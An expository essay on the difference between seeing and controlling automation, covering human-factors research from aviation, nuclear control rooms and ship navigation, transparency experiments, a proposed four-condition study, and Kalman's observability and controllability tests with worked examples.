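# Visibility and control in automation interfaces

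## Operators, displays and controls

An automation interface is the set of displays and controls a person uses to deal with a machine that runs a process by itself. Examples include an airliner's autopilot panel, the steering console on a ship's bridge, the screens in a chemical plant's control room and the window in which a user follows an AI agent's work. Specialists in human factors, the branch of engineering that fits equipment to the people who use it, want such an interface to let people both see and change what the machine is doing. An interface can provide the first ability without the second, so a person may watch an automated system in detail and have no way to stop, redirect or correct it.

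The meaning of "automation" changes over time. The National Research Council's *Automation* (1997), a chapter from a book on air traffic control, applies the word to any device or system that partly or fully takes over a function a human operator used to carry out. By that definition, a car's electric starter counted as automation when hand cranks were common but no longer does, while cruise control and autopilots still do.

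Automation acts on a controlled process, such as the flight of an aircraft or the making of paper. The operator is responsible for that process, even when the automation does all the work. Displays give the operator information from the automation, and controls send the operator's commands to it. Operators can often also observe the process directly, such as by looking through a window or hearing a familiar noise, but automation can prevent this. When paper mills moved their operators from the plant floor into control rooms, the operators lost the vibrations, sounds and smells that many of them had relied on, as Lee and Seppelt recount in *Human Factors in Automation Design*.

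Someone who steers by hand is part of a control loop. They push the system towards a desired state, use feedback to compare the actual state with the desired one, and correct the difference. When automation takes over that loop, the operator sets the goal, watches, and steps in if something goes wrong. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined it in remotely operated submersibles. *Supervisory Control Systems* (Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1983) listed jobs of this sort in nuclear and chemical plants, aircraft, ships, urban rail and hospital patient monitoring.

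### A panel without buttons

For example, in the reading room of a public library, the operator is the librarian, who is responsible for the readers' comfort. The controlled process is the heating of the room. The automation is a controller in the basement that compares the air temperature with a target and opens or closes the radiator valves. A panel by the door shows the room temperature (16 °C), the target (16 °C) and the mode (NIGHT), but it has no buttons. A heating contractor set the schedule from an office across town, and nobody told the contractor that the library now stays open on Thursday evenings. On those evenings, the librarian can see from the panel why the room is cold but can't use it to change the heating.

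NIGHT is a mode, a setting that determines the automation's goal and what the operator's inputs do. The controller holds the room at 21 °C in DAY and at 16 °C in NIGHT. A mode's effect on inputs is easier to overlook. Suppose the panel had a plus button that raised the current target in DAY but the next morning's target in NIGHT. A librarian who pressed it on a cold evening in NIGHT would see a number go up, but the room would stay cold.

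Aviation has more serious examples. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) describes a 1976 incident report about a wide-body airliner that came in to land with its autopilot in "control wheel steering". In that mode, pulling on the column commands a rate of movement instead of working the aircraft's controls directly. Ten to twenty feet above the runway, the aircraft seemed to hang in the air with its nose 14 degrees up, and its tail struck the ground. Nobody in the crew had noticed that the column was still working through the autopilot. Modes can also change without anyone touching the panel, as the library's does when the timer reaches evening. Woods and Sarter (1998) found in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* that airliner crews mostly discovered such mismatches from the aircraft's behaviour, for example when it flew past the point where it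 should have begun to descend.

Automation is visible when the interface shows the operator its state, activity, goals or limits. The library's heating is visible in this sense. The noun for this property is "apparency". Many writers call it "transparency", but that word can also mean the opposite, that the automation is so unobtrusive that nobody notices it.

Automation is accessible to an operator when it has a control that the operator can reach and is allowed to use, even if using it doesn't work. The library's heating is not accessible to the librarian. It would still be inaccessible if it had buttons under a locked cover, or buttons that required a code only the contractor knew. Giving the librarian the code to those buttons would make the heating accessible.

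Visible automation may still not be controllable. It is controllable only if an operator can change its behaviour as intended, by enough and in time. In a library, for example, buttons that shift the heating target by only one degree leave the room at 17 degrees, which is too cold. Buttons with the full range don't help that evening if the radiators need three hours to warm the room and the library shuts in two. A plus button that edits tomorrow's target may work perfectly, but the operator meant to change tonight's.

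Whether a system can be controlled depends on who the operator is. A contractor across town can control heating that the occupant cannot. Some specialists use terms that reflect this distinction. The National Research Council reports that Hopkin, who wrote on human factors in air traffic control, used "automation" only for functions in which no one but technical or maintenance staff could intervene, and called the rest "computer assistance". Control also does not require a display. An unmarked radiator knob lets a person control the heat but shows almost nothing.

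A well-known scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan implicitly separates visibility from control. The scale has ten levels, and at the lowest the human does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto it. From level 7 upwards the computer acts regardless. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in when the computer informs the human afterwards. It always does so at level 7, does so on request at level 8, and does so at level 9 if its own logic calls for it. Moving a system from level 9 down to level 7 therefore gives the operator more information but no more control over the decision. The National Research Council cites McDaniel's term "monitored automation" for automation that operators can watch but cannot change or override, and notes that watching it may still be worthwhile because of its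 effects elsewhere. The librarian, for example, can move the readers to a warmer room.

### Two gulfs

*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) explains the mental effort of using displays and controls in terms of two gulfs between a person's goals and a machine. The gulf of evaluation runs from the machine's state to the person's goals, and people cross it by working out what the system is doing and whether that is what they wanted. Good displays narrow this gulf. The gulf of execution runs from goals to machine, and people cross it by working out how to make the system do something else. To narrow it, a designer has to bring the commands closer to the way people think about the task.

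Suppose an operator wants to control how fast the water level in a tank rises, but the gauge shows only the level. The operator has to read the gauge repeatedly and work out the rate mentally. A gauge that shows the rate removes the need for this calculation, but it does not make the valve any easier to operate.

Pilots complain about both gulfs. The remarks that Woods and Sarter collected and paraphrased include two about evaluation, "What is it doing now?" and "Why did it do this?", and one about execution, "How do I stop this machine from doing this?" Explaining why the machine acted would not tell the pilot how to stop it. Pilots and instructors described cockpit automation as strong, sometimes silent, and difficult to direct when time is short. The difficulty of directing it concerns directability, the operator's ability to redirect an automated agent while it is working.

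The idea of a gulf fits less well here, because it fits best where a command exists but is hard to find or put together. Hutchins and colleagues do ask whether a user can express a wish in the language of an interface at all, before they ask how concisely. The librarian cannot, and neither training nor a manual would help, because the panel has no command for what the librarian wants.

The same work suggests why people confuse seeing something with being able to control it. In a "direct manipulation" interface, the kind most computer users now take for granted, users move a file by dragging its icon, so they can use what the screen displays as part of their next command. People who use such screens every day have good reason to expect that they can manipulate whatever they see, and a read-only panel may look no different from one that accepts commands.

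### The case for showing the operator more

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a problem with automating process plants. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These are mostly monitoring the system and taking over when something goes wrong, and automation makes people worse at both.

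Taking over from the automation requires manual skill, which fades without use, so a formerly expert operator may make the process swing around its target. It also requires an up-to-date sense of the plant. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to acquire one, but an operator responding to an alarm does not have that time. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot spend more than about half an hour effectively monitoring a source where very little happens. The automation may also hide a fault by correcting for drift until the drift becomes too large to correct. Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible if the computer decides faster than a person can, and on more factors, because nobody can then check its decisions as they happen.

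Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and she considered screens that would show the operator the correct values for each stage of a process. She doubted that these would help much, because an operator will not watch a screen for a failure that hardly ever happens, and a computer that can generate the correct values can do the comparison itself. She also proposed that operators control the process by hand for part of every shift or, if that is not possible, practice on a simulator. She cited a preliminary study by Ekkers and colleagues that treated information and control as separate features of a plant. Coherent information and a controllable process were each associated with low stress and good health among operators. Fast process dynamics and frequent actions that operators could not make directly on the interface were associated with high stress and poor health. These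 are only correlations, and Bainbridge says that she has greatly simplified them.

*The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989), written for a Royal Society meeting and due to appear in its *Philosophical Transactions* in 1990, makes a forceful case for feedback. Norman argued that in accidents critics blamed on "overautomation", the automation had mostly worked but had given the people in charge too little feedback and interaction. In 1985, the autopilot of a China Airlines 747 compensated for a slow loss of power in an outer engine until it no longer could, and the aircraft rolled and fell 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. Norman suggested that if the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead, the first officer would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more, and somebody would have looked into it. Autopilots did not report such corrections. Norman's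 explanation was that automation does not need the feedback, so a designer whose job is to make the device work can finish without providing any.

Norman's best example is a fuel leak described in a 1987 report. As the aircraft grew heavy on one side, the autopilot compensated by turning the control wheel, in plain sight of three people. They noticed the wheel only after the second officer spotted an odd reading on a fuel gauge. When Norman took part in an informal re-run in a NASA simulator, the second officer missed the wheel again, although he had read the report. Operators may therefore miss information even when it is visible. Norman conceded that nobody yet knew how to build automation that comments on its own work as a good colleague would, without nagging.

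Norman gives less weight to the role of control in his examples. The crew with the fuel leak were able to switch the autopilot off, and they confirmed their suspicion when they did so and felt the aircraft roll. Norman also describes a commuter aircraft that crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 with no automation involved. The first officer saw that the approach was too low and told the captain, who did not answer because he was incapacitated and possibly already dead. When United Airlines staged such incapacitations in a simulator, a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground, and first officers were markedly reluctant to take control. Norman counts the Cape Cod crash as a failure of feedback and interaction, which fairly describes the captain's silence, but the first officer also did not take the controls despite knowing that the aircraft was too low.

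Billings turned concerns of this kind into design principles for airliners. He called the approach human-centred automation, meaning automation that works cooperatively with its operators towards stated objectives. The principles begin with the axiom that pilots must be in command because they bear responsibility for the safety of the flight. To command effectively, they must be involved, and to be involved, they must be informed.

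Billings argues that pilots must be involved in order to command, and informed in order to be involved. This makes information necessary for command, but he nowhere says it is sufficient. Under a separate requirement, which he calls subordination, automation should not assume command except in situations defined in advance, and pilots must be able to countermand it easily. He also warns that too much information can be as dangerous as too little, and notes that the China Airlines crew missed several indications that were clearly visible.

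The part of Billings's framework about informing people looks easiest to adopt. *Development of a framework of human-centered automation for the nuclear industry* took up the whole framework with power plants in mind, and Lee and Seppelt include enhanced feedback among their main strategies for designing automation of any kind. Some of the appeal is probably practical, since a designer can add a display without reopening the argument about whose command prevails. But the librarian in the cold reading room already has an accurate display, which raises the question of what visibility leaves undone.

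## What making automation visible achieves

Researchers have tested better displays in nuclear control-room simulators, in simulated military missions and with ship navigators. Most of their results favour showing the operator more. Whether those results would help someone in the librarian's position depends on what the researchers added to the display and whether the operators could intervene in the automation.

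### Apparency and its opposite

Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) treat apparency as a design principle in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, a report for Idaho National Laboratory. Under this principle, operators should be able to see the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities, inner workings, performance and effects. An interface has more apparency the more of these seven things it shows a particular operator.

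The library's panel shows a goal (the target of 16 °C) and an effect (the room temperature), and the word NIGHT is a clue to the controller's inner workings. A fuller panel might also show that the controller is responsible for the reading room but not the hallway, that the radiators need three hours to warm the room, that the valves are shut, and that the controller has held its target all week. The librarian would then have all seven kinds of information but still no button for changing the heating.

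An earlier version of the list, in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019), left out inner workings and performance. Skraaning and Jamieson added both a year later because they kept finding new expectations in other people's work. Two interfaces that both count as transparent may therefore show quite different information, which makes experiments on them hard to compare.

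Apparency is a property of the interface, and an operator may still learn nothing from looking at it. The airline crew Norman described could see the autopilot's correction but didn't notice it. Researchers measure situation awareness to find out what operators have taken in. Endsley (1995) divided situation awareness into perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next.

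Engineers who work on remotely controlled robots use "transparency" to mean the opposite of apparency. They call equipment transparent when the operator looks through it to the task. Someone moving a robot arm in another room can feel as if they were handling the object directly, provided there is no noticeable delay and the grip gives good feedback. Skraaning and colleagues call this "seeing-through" transparency, and they use "seeing-into" transparency for displays that show how the automation works. A client who orders "transparent automation" could therefore receive either a screen full of explanations or a machine that users don't notice.

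To avoid this confusion, they propose going back to the term "apparency", which they credit to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on undersea vehicles. They still use "seeing-into transparency" in most of their report. They consider seeing-through design acceptable in some cases. Electronic stability control in cars, for example, silently corrects for lost grip in braking and steering and saves thousands of lives a year, and they see little technical reason to show drivers its workings. They cite the hidden flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX as a case where the same approach failed.

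### Glass, translucent and black boxes

Skraaning and colleagues also sort design approaches by how much of the automation's workings the operator can see. The operator can see the workings of a glass box, but only what goes into and comes out of a black box. They apply the term "black box" both to machine-learning methods such as deep learning, which nobody can follow in detail, and to control methods that engineers understand completely but consider robust enough to hide, such as the "fly-by-wire" systems that carry a pilot's commands to the control surfaces electronically.

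The three authors added the translucent box themselves, drawing on research into explaining AI systems. Developers who cannot make a complex model understandable can still produce a simplified account of it afterwards, for instance by showing which inputs mattered most to a result. This gives an operator what the authors call attainable comprehension, enough understanding to justify relying on a decision without following how the machine reached it. The authors found no existing method for designing translucent automation and offer the category as something to develop.

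The boxes classify automation by what it shows and leave out what the operator can do to it. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that "visibility does not necessarily imply controllability" and that a glass box may provide no access to control. It places the Coactive System Model, which includes directability, in the glass box with frameworks that cover only information. A fly-by-wire aircraft is classed as a black box even though its pilot steers it continuously.

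### Three levels of explanation

Many recent experiments on apparency use or adapt the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, which Chen and her colleagues proposed in 2014 for people working with military robots and planning software. An "agent" here is any automation that pursues goals with some independence. The model has three levels, which correspond to Endsley's perceiving, comprehending and projecting. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes a display for a robotic mule that carries supplies for an infantry squad. The table compares elements of that display with what the library's panel might show at each level.

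| SAT level | What the display adds | The robotic mule | The library's heating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and plans | Location, current goal, remaining resources | "Room 16 °C, target 16 °C, NIGHT" |
| 2 | Reasoning and constraints | An icon for its strongest "motivator", such as saving time | "Timer set for closing at 18:00" |
| 3 | Predicted results and their uncertainty | Expected arrival time and use of resources, with a halo around uncertain items | "Room will still be 16 °C at 20:00" |

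Experimenters usually add the levels cumulatively, so one group of trials has level 1, the next has levels 1 and 2, and so on. Some treat uncertainty as a further step.

Chen and colleagues give an example of what the original SAT model leaves out. An agent reports that its plan takes three constraints into account. The operator has intelligence reports that the agent lacks, knows that one constraint no longer matters, and instructs the agent to ignore it. The agent's explanation lets the operator discover the error, but the operator must give an instruction to correct it, and none of the model's levels covers instructions. Chen and colleagues later extended the model to include two-way communication, so that the operator can feed goals and reasons into the agent's decisions.

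### Three experiments in a nuclear control room

Skraaning and Jamieson ran the most realistic tests, three studies with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the behaviour of a whole nuclear plant. Two of the studies dealt with automation of individual components, including controllers, protection systems and interlocks, which block an action until certain conditions hold. The crews operated the plant themselves and responded when something went wrong.

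van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of 17 experiments, give the details. The more transparent interfaces showed automatic activity beside the relevant component on the plant displays, offered separate screens for inspecting controllers and programs, and announced in speech and text what the automation was doing. With these additions the crews responded faster to both minor and major upsets, detected more deviations in the process, and got further with tasks such as a start-up sequence. They also rated their tasks as less complex.

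Crews reported better awareness of the situation when the automation announced which equipment had failed and why, but not when it announced only which equipment had failed. They rated themselves on a questionnaire called SART, which van de Merwe and colleagues suspect measures people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. In another study in their review, participants' awareness improved when it was measured with factual questions about the situation, but not when it was measured with SART.

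In Skraaning and Jamieson's remaining study, the automation took over the procedures and brought the plant up from a cold start. The crews monitored it and intervened when it was interrupted. Some had to infer what the automation was doing from readings of the plant. Others had dedicated displays that showed the current step, any alerts, the actions still to come and those already taken. The displays produced no measurable improvement in awareness, workload, self-rated performance or the goals the crews achieved. Crews with the displays detected fewer process deviations and checked system information less often. Skraaning and colleagues later cited this as a case of apparency distracting operators from their main tasks.

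The experiments are consistent with the idea that displays help people who are running a plant and fail people who are only supervising one, but they cannot establish it because too much changed at once. The automation controlled a whole plant instead of single components, and the new information was on separate screens, whereas much of it had previously been next to the valve or pump it concerned. The crews were also unfamiliar with automation that ran a plant by itself. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude only that designers should be cautious about extending the principle from components to agents.

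### The robotic mule, the convoy and the planner

Participants in the robotic-mule experiment watched a simulated street scene for threats while keeping track of the robot through its display. Each used four versions of the display in turn, from level 1 alone up to all three levels with uncertainty. The experimenters interrupted them to ask what the robot was doing, why, and what it would do next. Chen and colleagues report that participants understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its next state better with all three levels than with two. They also trusted the robot more, and their workload did not increase. Adding uncertainty brought no further gain, and participants answered questions about the robot's current state equally well with every version.

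The effects were moderate. Chen and colleagues report them as eta squared, the share of the variation in scores that is associated with the difference in displays. Eta squared was .061 and .066 for awareness and .097 for trust, so more than nine-tenths of the variation had other sources. Skraaning and colleagues give "0.6–0.7" for awareness in a mule experiment and call it small. A true value of 0.6 would be very large, so the most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point.

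In one experiment, participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while a planner called RoboLeader recommended changes of route, some of which they should have refused. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw both the reason and the age of the information, such as "1 hour". Participants who saw the reason alone chose better routes and accepted fewer recommendations uncritically. Adding the age of the information removed the benefit, probably because participants didn't know how to interpret an hour-old report of fog. The other two groups also reported more trust in RoboLeader than the group that saw the reason alone. An increase in trust is therefore weak evidence that a display is good, unless operators are trusting the automation when they should.

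In a follow-up, participants could see information about both the original and the proposed route. The reasons then did little to help anyone, and they seemed to harm people who scored high on a questionnaire about their tendency to be complacent.

Experiments with planning software have produced the most consistent benefits. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants sent unmanned vehicles on missions. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a second choice. The top recommendation was wrong in three out of eight missions because the agent lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent. Participants made better choices and trusted the agent more as the display went from showing level 1 alone to showing all three levels, and they took no longer and reported no more workload.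 When Stowers and colleagues repeated the study with a modified interface, performance was again best with the fullest display, but participants took longer to decide.

Skraaning and colleagues considered this evidence too weak to support the SAT model as a basis for design. Performance and trust improved in some studies or blocks of trials but not in others. Few experiments had measured awareness, and improvements in workload appeared only in selected parts of the data. Designers had also interpreted the levels inconsistently, sometimes within one interface, so that one team's level 2 contained what another had put in level 3. A study of level 2 therefore tests only that team's version of it. Skraaning and colleagues also wanted a control condition without any SAT information, to show what the first level contributes.

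Their criticism of the model is fair. It is a weaker objection to the general idea that displays help, because an experiment can show that a particular screen improved decisions even if nobody agrees on which level the screen belongs to.

### Navigators and newer results

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 experienced professional ship navigators to interpret an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The researchers built sixteen traffic situations, some simple and some complex, and four versions of the display that showed different amounts of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, describes the work behind the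 displays, which included interviews and observations with 11 navigators about how they avoid collisions, and design workshops with five.

Navigators had better awareness with the fuller displays and reported no more workload. They generally understood less and took longer in complex traffic, but when the display showed more of the system's reasoning, they understood that reasoning well even in heavy traffic. However, they needed longer to grasp the system's decision when the display included the reasoning. The researchers therefore warn against applying the principle unchanged to situations where seconds matter, such as a collision.

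The navigators had to interpret the system but not take control of the ship from it, although van de Merwe's *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* describes the future remote operator as someone who will monitor, assist and take over. An operator who understands the planned turn two seconds later has two seconds less to change it, and a comprehension test doesn't show whether that delay matters.

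Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, found more mixed results. Participants preferred the layers of information that helped them predict what would happen, but their awareness did not improve evenly. The researchers also noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making, which is a drawback in people whose role is to intervene.

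Newer laboratory work confirms that transparency helps people decide whether to accept or reject advice, and gives more detail on how. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 undergraduates each completed 200 missions in which software recommended one of two unmanned vehicles and was correct three times out of four. In half the missions, participants saw how the software weighed speed, fuel and the risk of discovery. In the other half, they also saw its calculations, the environmental factors it had considered and their predicted effect on each vehicle. With the fuller information, they used the advice more accurately, decided faster and felt their workload was lower. About half the participants were also told whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. They relied on the advice less when confidence was lower, but they rejected more good advice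 as well as more bad advice, and did no better overall.

Accuracy in such a task means accepting good advice and refusing bad advice. The same article reviews earlier experiments by Tatasciore and co-workers, in which fuller displays mainly helped participants accept good advice. It also reports that Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found participants got worse at refusing bad advice. A display may make operators more likely to accept the machine's advice without making them much better at catching its mistakes, which is the usual reason for keeping an operator.

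*Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues that pooled experiments of this kind. Transparency had a large effect on the combined accuracy of the person and the automation, and a medium effect on speed. It also raised awareness and made people depend on the automation more. Greater dependence helps when the automation is right, but it has drawbacks for an operator who has to catch the exceptions. An average over many studies cannot show which exceptions people missed.

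### What the participants were able to do

Van de Merwe and colleagues sorted the 17 experiments in their review by what people did with the automation. In six, participants judged proposals. In five, they supervised an automated system and could step in, for instance to put a robot back on its track. In the other six, including the robotic mule study, they only watched. The mule's display had no way to give the robot instructions, but Chen and colleagues said they planned to add controls for changing the priority of its constraints.

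Participants understood the mule and predicted its behaviour without being able to change it, so improving awareness does not require any power to act. This is the clearest experimental counterpart to the librarian's panel, though the researchers were interested in something else.

In their review, van de Merwe and colleagues find the evidence promising for people who respond to proposals and for people who supervise, but they do not extend this conclusion to people who only monitor. A display may be more useful to people who can act on what they learn from it. But the experiments in the three groups also differed in task, equipment and participants. Twelve of the 17 used people without expertise in the job, such as students, and sample sizes ran from 10 to 176. Comparing these studies can therefore suggest that a display's value depends on how much control people have, but testing this would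 require an experiment that varies control.

Neither the SAT studies described here nor the navigators' study varied directability. In the SAT studies, everyone who used the planning software could choose the other plan, whichever display they had, and nobody who watched the mule could redirect it. The review found no experiments on the Coactive System Model, the framework that treats directability as a separate requirement.

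In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let participants choose how much information to see. These participants used the automation no more accurately than those with a fixed level of transparency. Choosing what a display shows does not give people control over what the automation does, just as switching a heating panel from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not warm the room.

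In other experiments, the designers improved information and control together. In *Utility of Automation Function Transparency and Usability in Supervisory Control*, Kaber had 48 people supervise a simulated drone with one of three interfaces: a baseline close to a commercial product, a degraded version, and an enhanced version intended to be more transparent. Participants with the enhanced interface detected warnings in about 4 seconds, compared with nearly 10 for each of the other two. They correctly answered 95% of questions about the drone and its mission, compared with 91% for the baseline and 82% for the degraded interface. Their workload averaged 37 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 44 and 49.

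These differences are large and useful, but extra information was only one of the changes in the enhanced interface. It also had reorganised command menus and new tools that automatically read off a target's coordinates and measured distances. Participants made no error with the coordinate tool, while those using the baseline were off by about 90 metres on average. That is expected when a tool does the task, so it is little evidence of whether seeing more helped. An engineer can reasonably choose the enhanced interface as a whole, but a researcher would need to test its features separately to learn what visibility contributed.

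### An experiment that would separate the two

The obvious way to separate the effects of visibility and control is to vary them independently, which gives four conditions. Suppose navigators supervise a collision-avoidance system on a simulated ship, and in some encounters the system plans to pass another vessel too closely. Half the navigators see the planned course, the reasons for it and the predicted passing distance. The other half see only the chart, the radar and their own ship's movement. Within each half, some navigators have a control that can change the course enough, and in time, to avoid the close pass, and the rest have none.

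| | No course control | Working course control |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan hidden** | Learns of the close pass late and cannot prevent it | Can turn the ship but must guess what the system is about to do |
| **Plan shown** | Sees the close pass coming and cannot prevent it | Sees it coming and can prevent it |

The experimenters would measure awareness with factual questions and record how soon each navigator noticed a bad plan. They would also need to measure the outcome for the ship, such as its closest distance D to the other vessel. The benefit of the display for navigators with control is D(shown, control) − D(hidden, control). For those without control, it is D(shown, none) − D(hidden, none). Subtracting the second difference from the first gives the statistical interaction, which is how much more the display helps navigators who can act on it.

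A display cannot widen the gap between the ships if the navigator cannot control the rudder. The effect on awareness scores is harder to predict. People who cannot act might watch as carefully as people who can, or they might stop paying attention, in which case removing control would gradually reduce the benefit of the display as well. It is also unclear how well people use a control when they can't see what the automation is about to do. They might turn towards the danger just as the system was turning away from it, and do worse than if they had left it alone.

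Two additions would make the experiment more informative. The first is a condition with a control that works too slowly or too weakly, like the library buttons that shift the target by a single degree. This would separate accessible automation from controllable automation and show how long navigators persist with a useless control before trying something else. The second is to let everyone warn the other vessel by radio, so that navigators without course control could still use early knowledge to improve the outcome.

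Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020), in their robot swarm study *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*, had operators supervise four groups of 200 simulated drones, with each group choosing the best of several sites. They combined different decision-making algorithms with different visualisations and found that no single combination was most transparent. They did not compare different means of operator control.

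Several of the earlier studies that Roundtree and colleagues review did vary control. Operators steered swarms by selecting subgroups or by placing beacons that influenced any robot within range, and each method worked better in some conditions than in others. In one study of a simulated colony, the experimenters varied both the operator's influence and the reliability of the information about candidate sites. Low influence gave good results when the information was reliable, but high influence was best when it was inaccurate or incomplete. This is close to the four-way design because the value of control depended on the information, but that information was about the sites, whereas apparency is about the automation.

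The nearest match comes from outside process control. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) studied people using machine-learning models. They varied both whether people saw explanations of the model's decisions and whether they could give it corrective feedback. In one experiment, with a weaker model, explanations frustrated people who had no way to give feedback. In another, with a better model, the results suggested that designers should not ask users for detailed corrections without also explaining the model's decisions.

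Feedback of this kind is a weak form of control. A user who corrects a model hopes that it will do better next time, while a navigator needs the ship to turn now. The researchers also concentrated on what users felt and expected, so their experiments do not show how much better people direct automation when they can see how it works. The experiments do suggest that explaining a model without giving users a way to correct it can leave them more frustrated. Participants expected the model to correct itself over time, whether or not they had seen explanations or been able to give feedback.

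## Why observing a system and controlling it are separate mathematical properties

Few of the experiments on apparency varied what people could do to the automation, so they leave open how far people can see what a system is doing without being able to control it, or control it without seeing. Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems, gives a partial, theoretical answer. Around 1960, Rudolf Kalman, a Hungarian-American engineer, defined observability and controllability exactly. A system can have either property without the other, and a short calculation shows which of them it has.

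### State, input and output

Kalman's description begins with the state of a system, a set of numbers that contains everything about its past that affects its future. The state of a turning ship can be described by its heading and rate of turn. Someone who knows both, and knows how the rudder will move next, can predict the heading without knowing the ship's earlier movements. Inputs, such as the rudder angle, change the state from outside. Outputs are instrument readings of the state.

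Two equations connect them:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

y = Cx

Here x is the list of state variables, u the inputs and y the outputs, and dx/dt is the rate at which the state changes. The matrix A describes how the state changes on its own, B how the inputs affect it, and C how the state variables combine into the outputs. The equations are linear, so doubling an input doubles its effect.

For an interface, C stands for the display and B for the controls. Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues (2020), in *Trust-based user-interface design for human-automation systems*, define a user interface as the output y, and treat designing one as choosing the rows of C. B depends on whose controls we mean. In the library, the contractor's schedule moves the radiator valves, so the contractor's B is nonzero, while the librarian's B is zero however good the panel is.

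### The rank tests

A system is controllable in Kalman's sense if some input can take it from any state to any other in finite time. It is observable if someone who knows the three matrices can work out its state from a record of its inputs and outputs.

Engineers test for controllability by counting the independent directions in which the inputs can push the state. Some pushes are indirect. A rudder acts on a ship's rate of turn, and the rate of turn then changes the heading, so one rudder can set both. In a system that moves in steps, the indirect push appears at the second step:

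x(1) = Ax(0) + Bu(0)

x(2) = A²x(0) + ABu(0) + Bu(1)

The earlier input now acts through AB and the later one through B. With n state variables, terms beyond Aⁿ⁻¹B add no new directions. The system is therefore controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n. The rank is the size of the largest set of columns in which no column is a linear combination of the others.

The test for observability applies the same method to readings. A gauge reading gives Cx, its rate of change gives CAx once we allow for the inputs, and higher derivatives give the later terms. A compass shows only the heading, but watching it swing reveals the rate of turn. The system is observable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n.

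The two tests have the same form, but the controllability test does not involve C, and the observability test does not involve B. A designer who adds gauges, explanations or forecasts changes C, which can raise the rank of the observability matrix but does not change the controllability matrix.

### A fault that the operator can only watch

Take a system with two state variables, one lever and one gauge, where A = diag(−1, 1), B = (1, 0)ᵀ and C = (1, 1). Written out, this is

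dx₁/dt = −x₁ + u

dx₂/dt = x₂

y = x₁ + x₂

Left alone, x₁ fades and x₂ grows. The lever acts on x₁, and the gauge shows the sum of the two.

The observability matrix has the rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which are independent, so its rank is 2. The operator can therefore determine both variables, although the gauge shows only their sum, y = x₁ + x₂. The needle moves at the rate dy/dt = −x₁ + x₂ + u, and combining this with the reading gives x₂ = (y + dy/dt − u)/2. Suppose x₁ is 1, x₂ is 0.1 and the lever is at zero, so u = 0. The gauge reads 1.1 and is falling by 0.9 per second, and the formula recovers x₂ = (1.1 − 0.9)/2 = 0.1.

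The controllability matrix has the columns (1, 0)ᵀ and (−1, 0)ᵀ. One is the negative of the other, so the rank is only 1. This is because u does not appear in the equation for x₂. Starting from 0.1, x₂ grows to about 14.8 after five seconds wherever the operator puts the lever. Giving x₂ its own dial, or a curve predicting its growth, would spare the operator the arithmetic but would not slow the growth.

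The gauge can also mislead an operator who only glances at it. With the lever at zero, the reading falls from 1.1 to about 0.63 over the first 1.15 seconds, because x₁ fades faster than x₂ grows. The operator can also use the lever to move the needle. Once the operator has driven x₁ to the exact opposite of x₂, a lever setting of −2x₂ keeps the gauge at zero, even though after five seconds x₂ would be 14.8 and x₁ would be −14.8. An operator who judges by the needle could easily mistake this control over the readings, which engineers call output controllability, for control over the state.

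A rank of 1 is not always a problem. If we connect the lever to x₂ instead, so that B = (0, 1)ᵀ, the controllability matrix again has rank 1, but the variable the operator cannot reach is now the one that fades, with less than 1% of it remaining after five seconds. Engineers call such a system stabilisable. *Minding the Cyber-Physical Gap* describes observability and controllability as necessary for solving almost any control problem, though usually not sufficient in complex systems. Calling them necessary is a little strong, because an operator often doesn't need to control a variable that settles by itself.

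### A working lever and a gauge that misses the fault

With the same A, if the lever pushes both variables and the gauge shows only x₁, then B = (1, 1)ᵀ and C = (1, 0). The controllability matrix has the columns (1, 1)ᵀ and (−1, 1)ᵀ and rank 2, so the operator can steer the system to any state. The observability matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and rank 1, so the operator cannot determine x₂ from the gauge.

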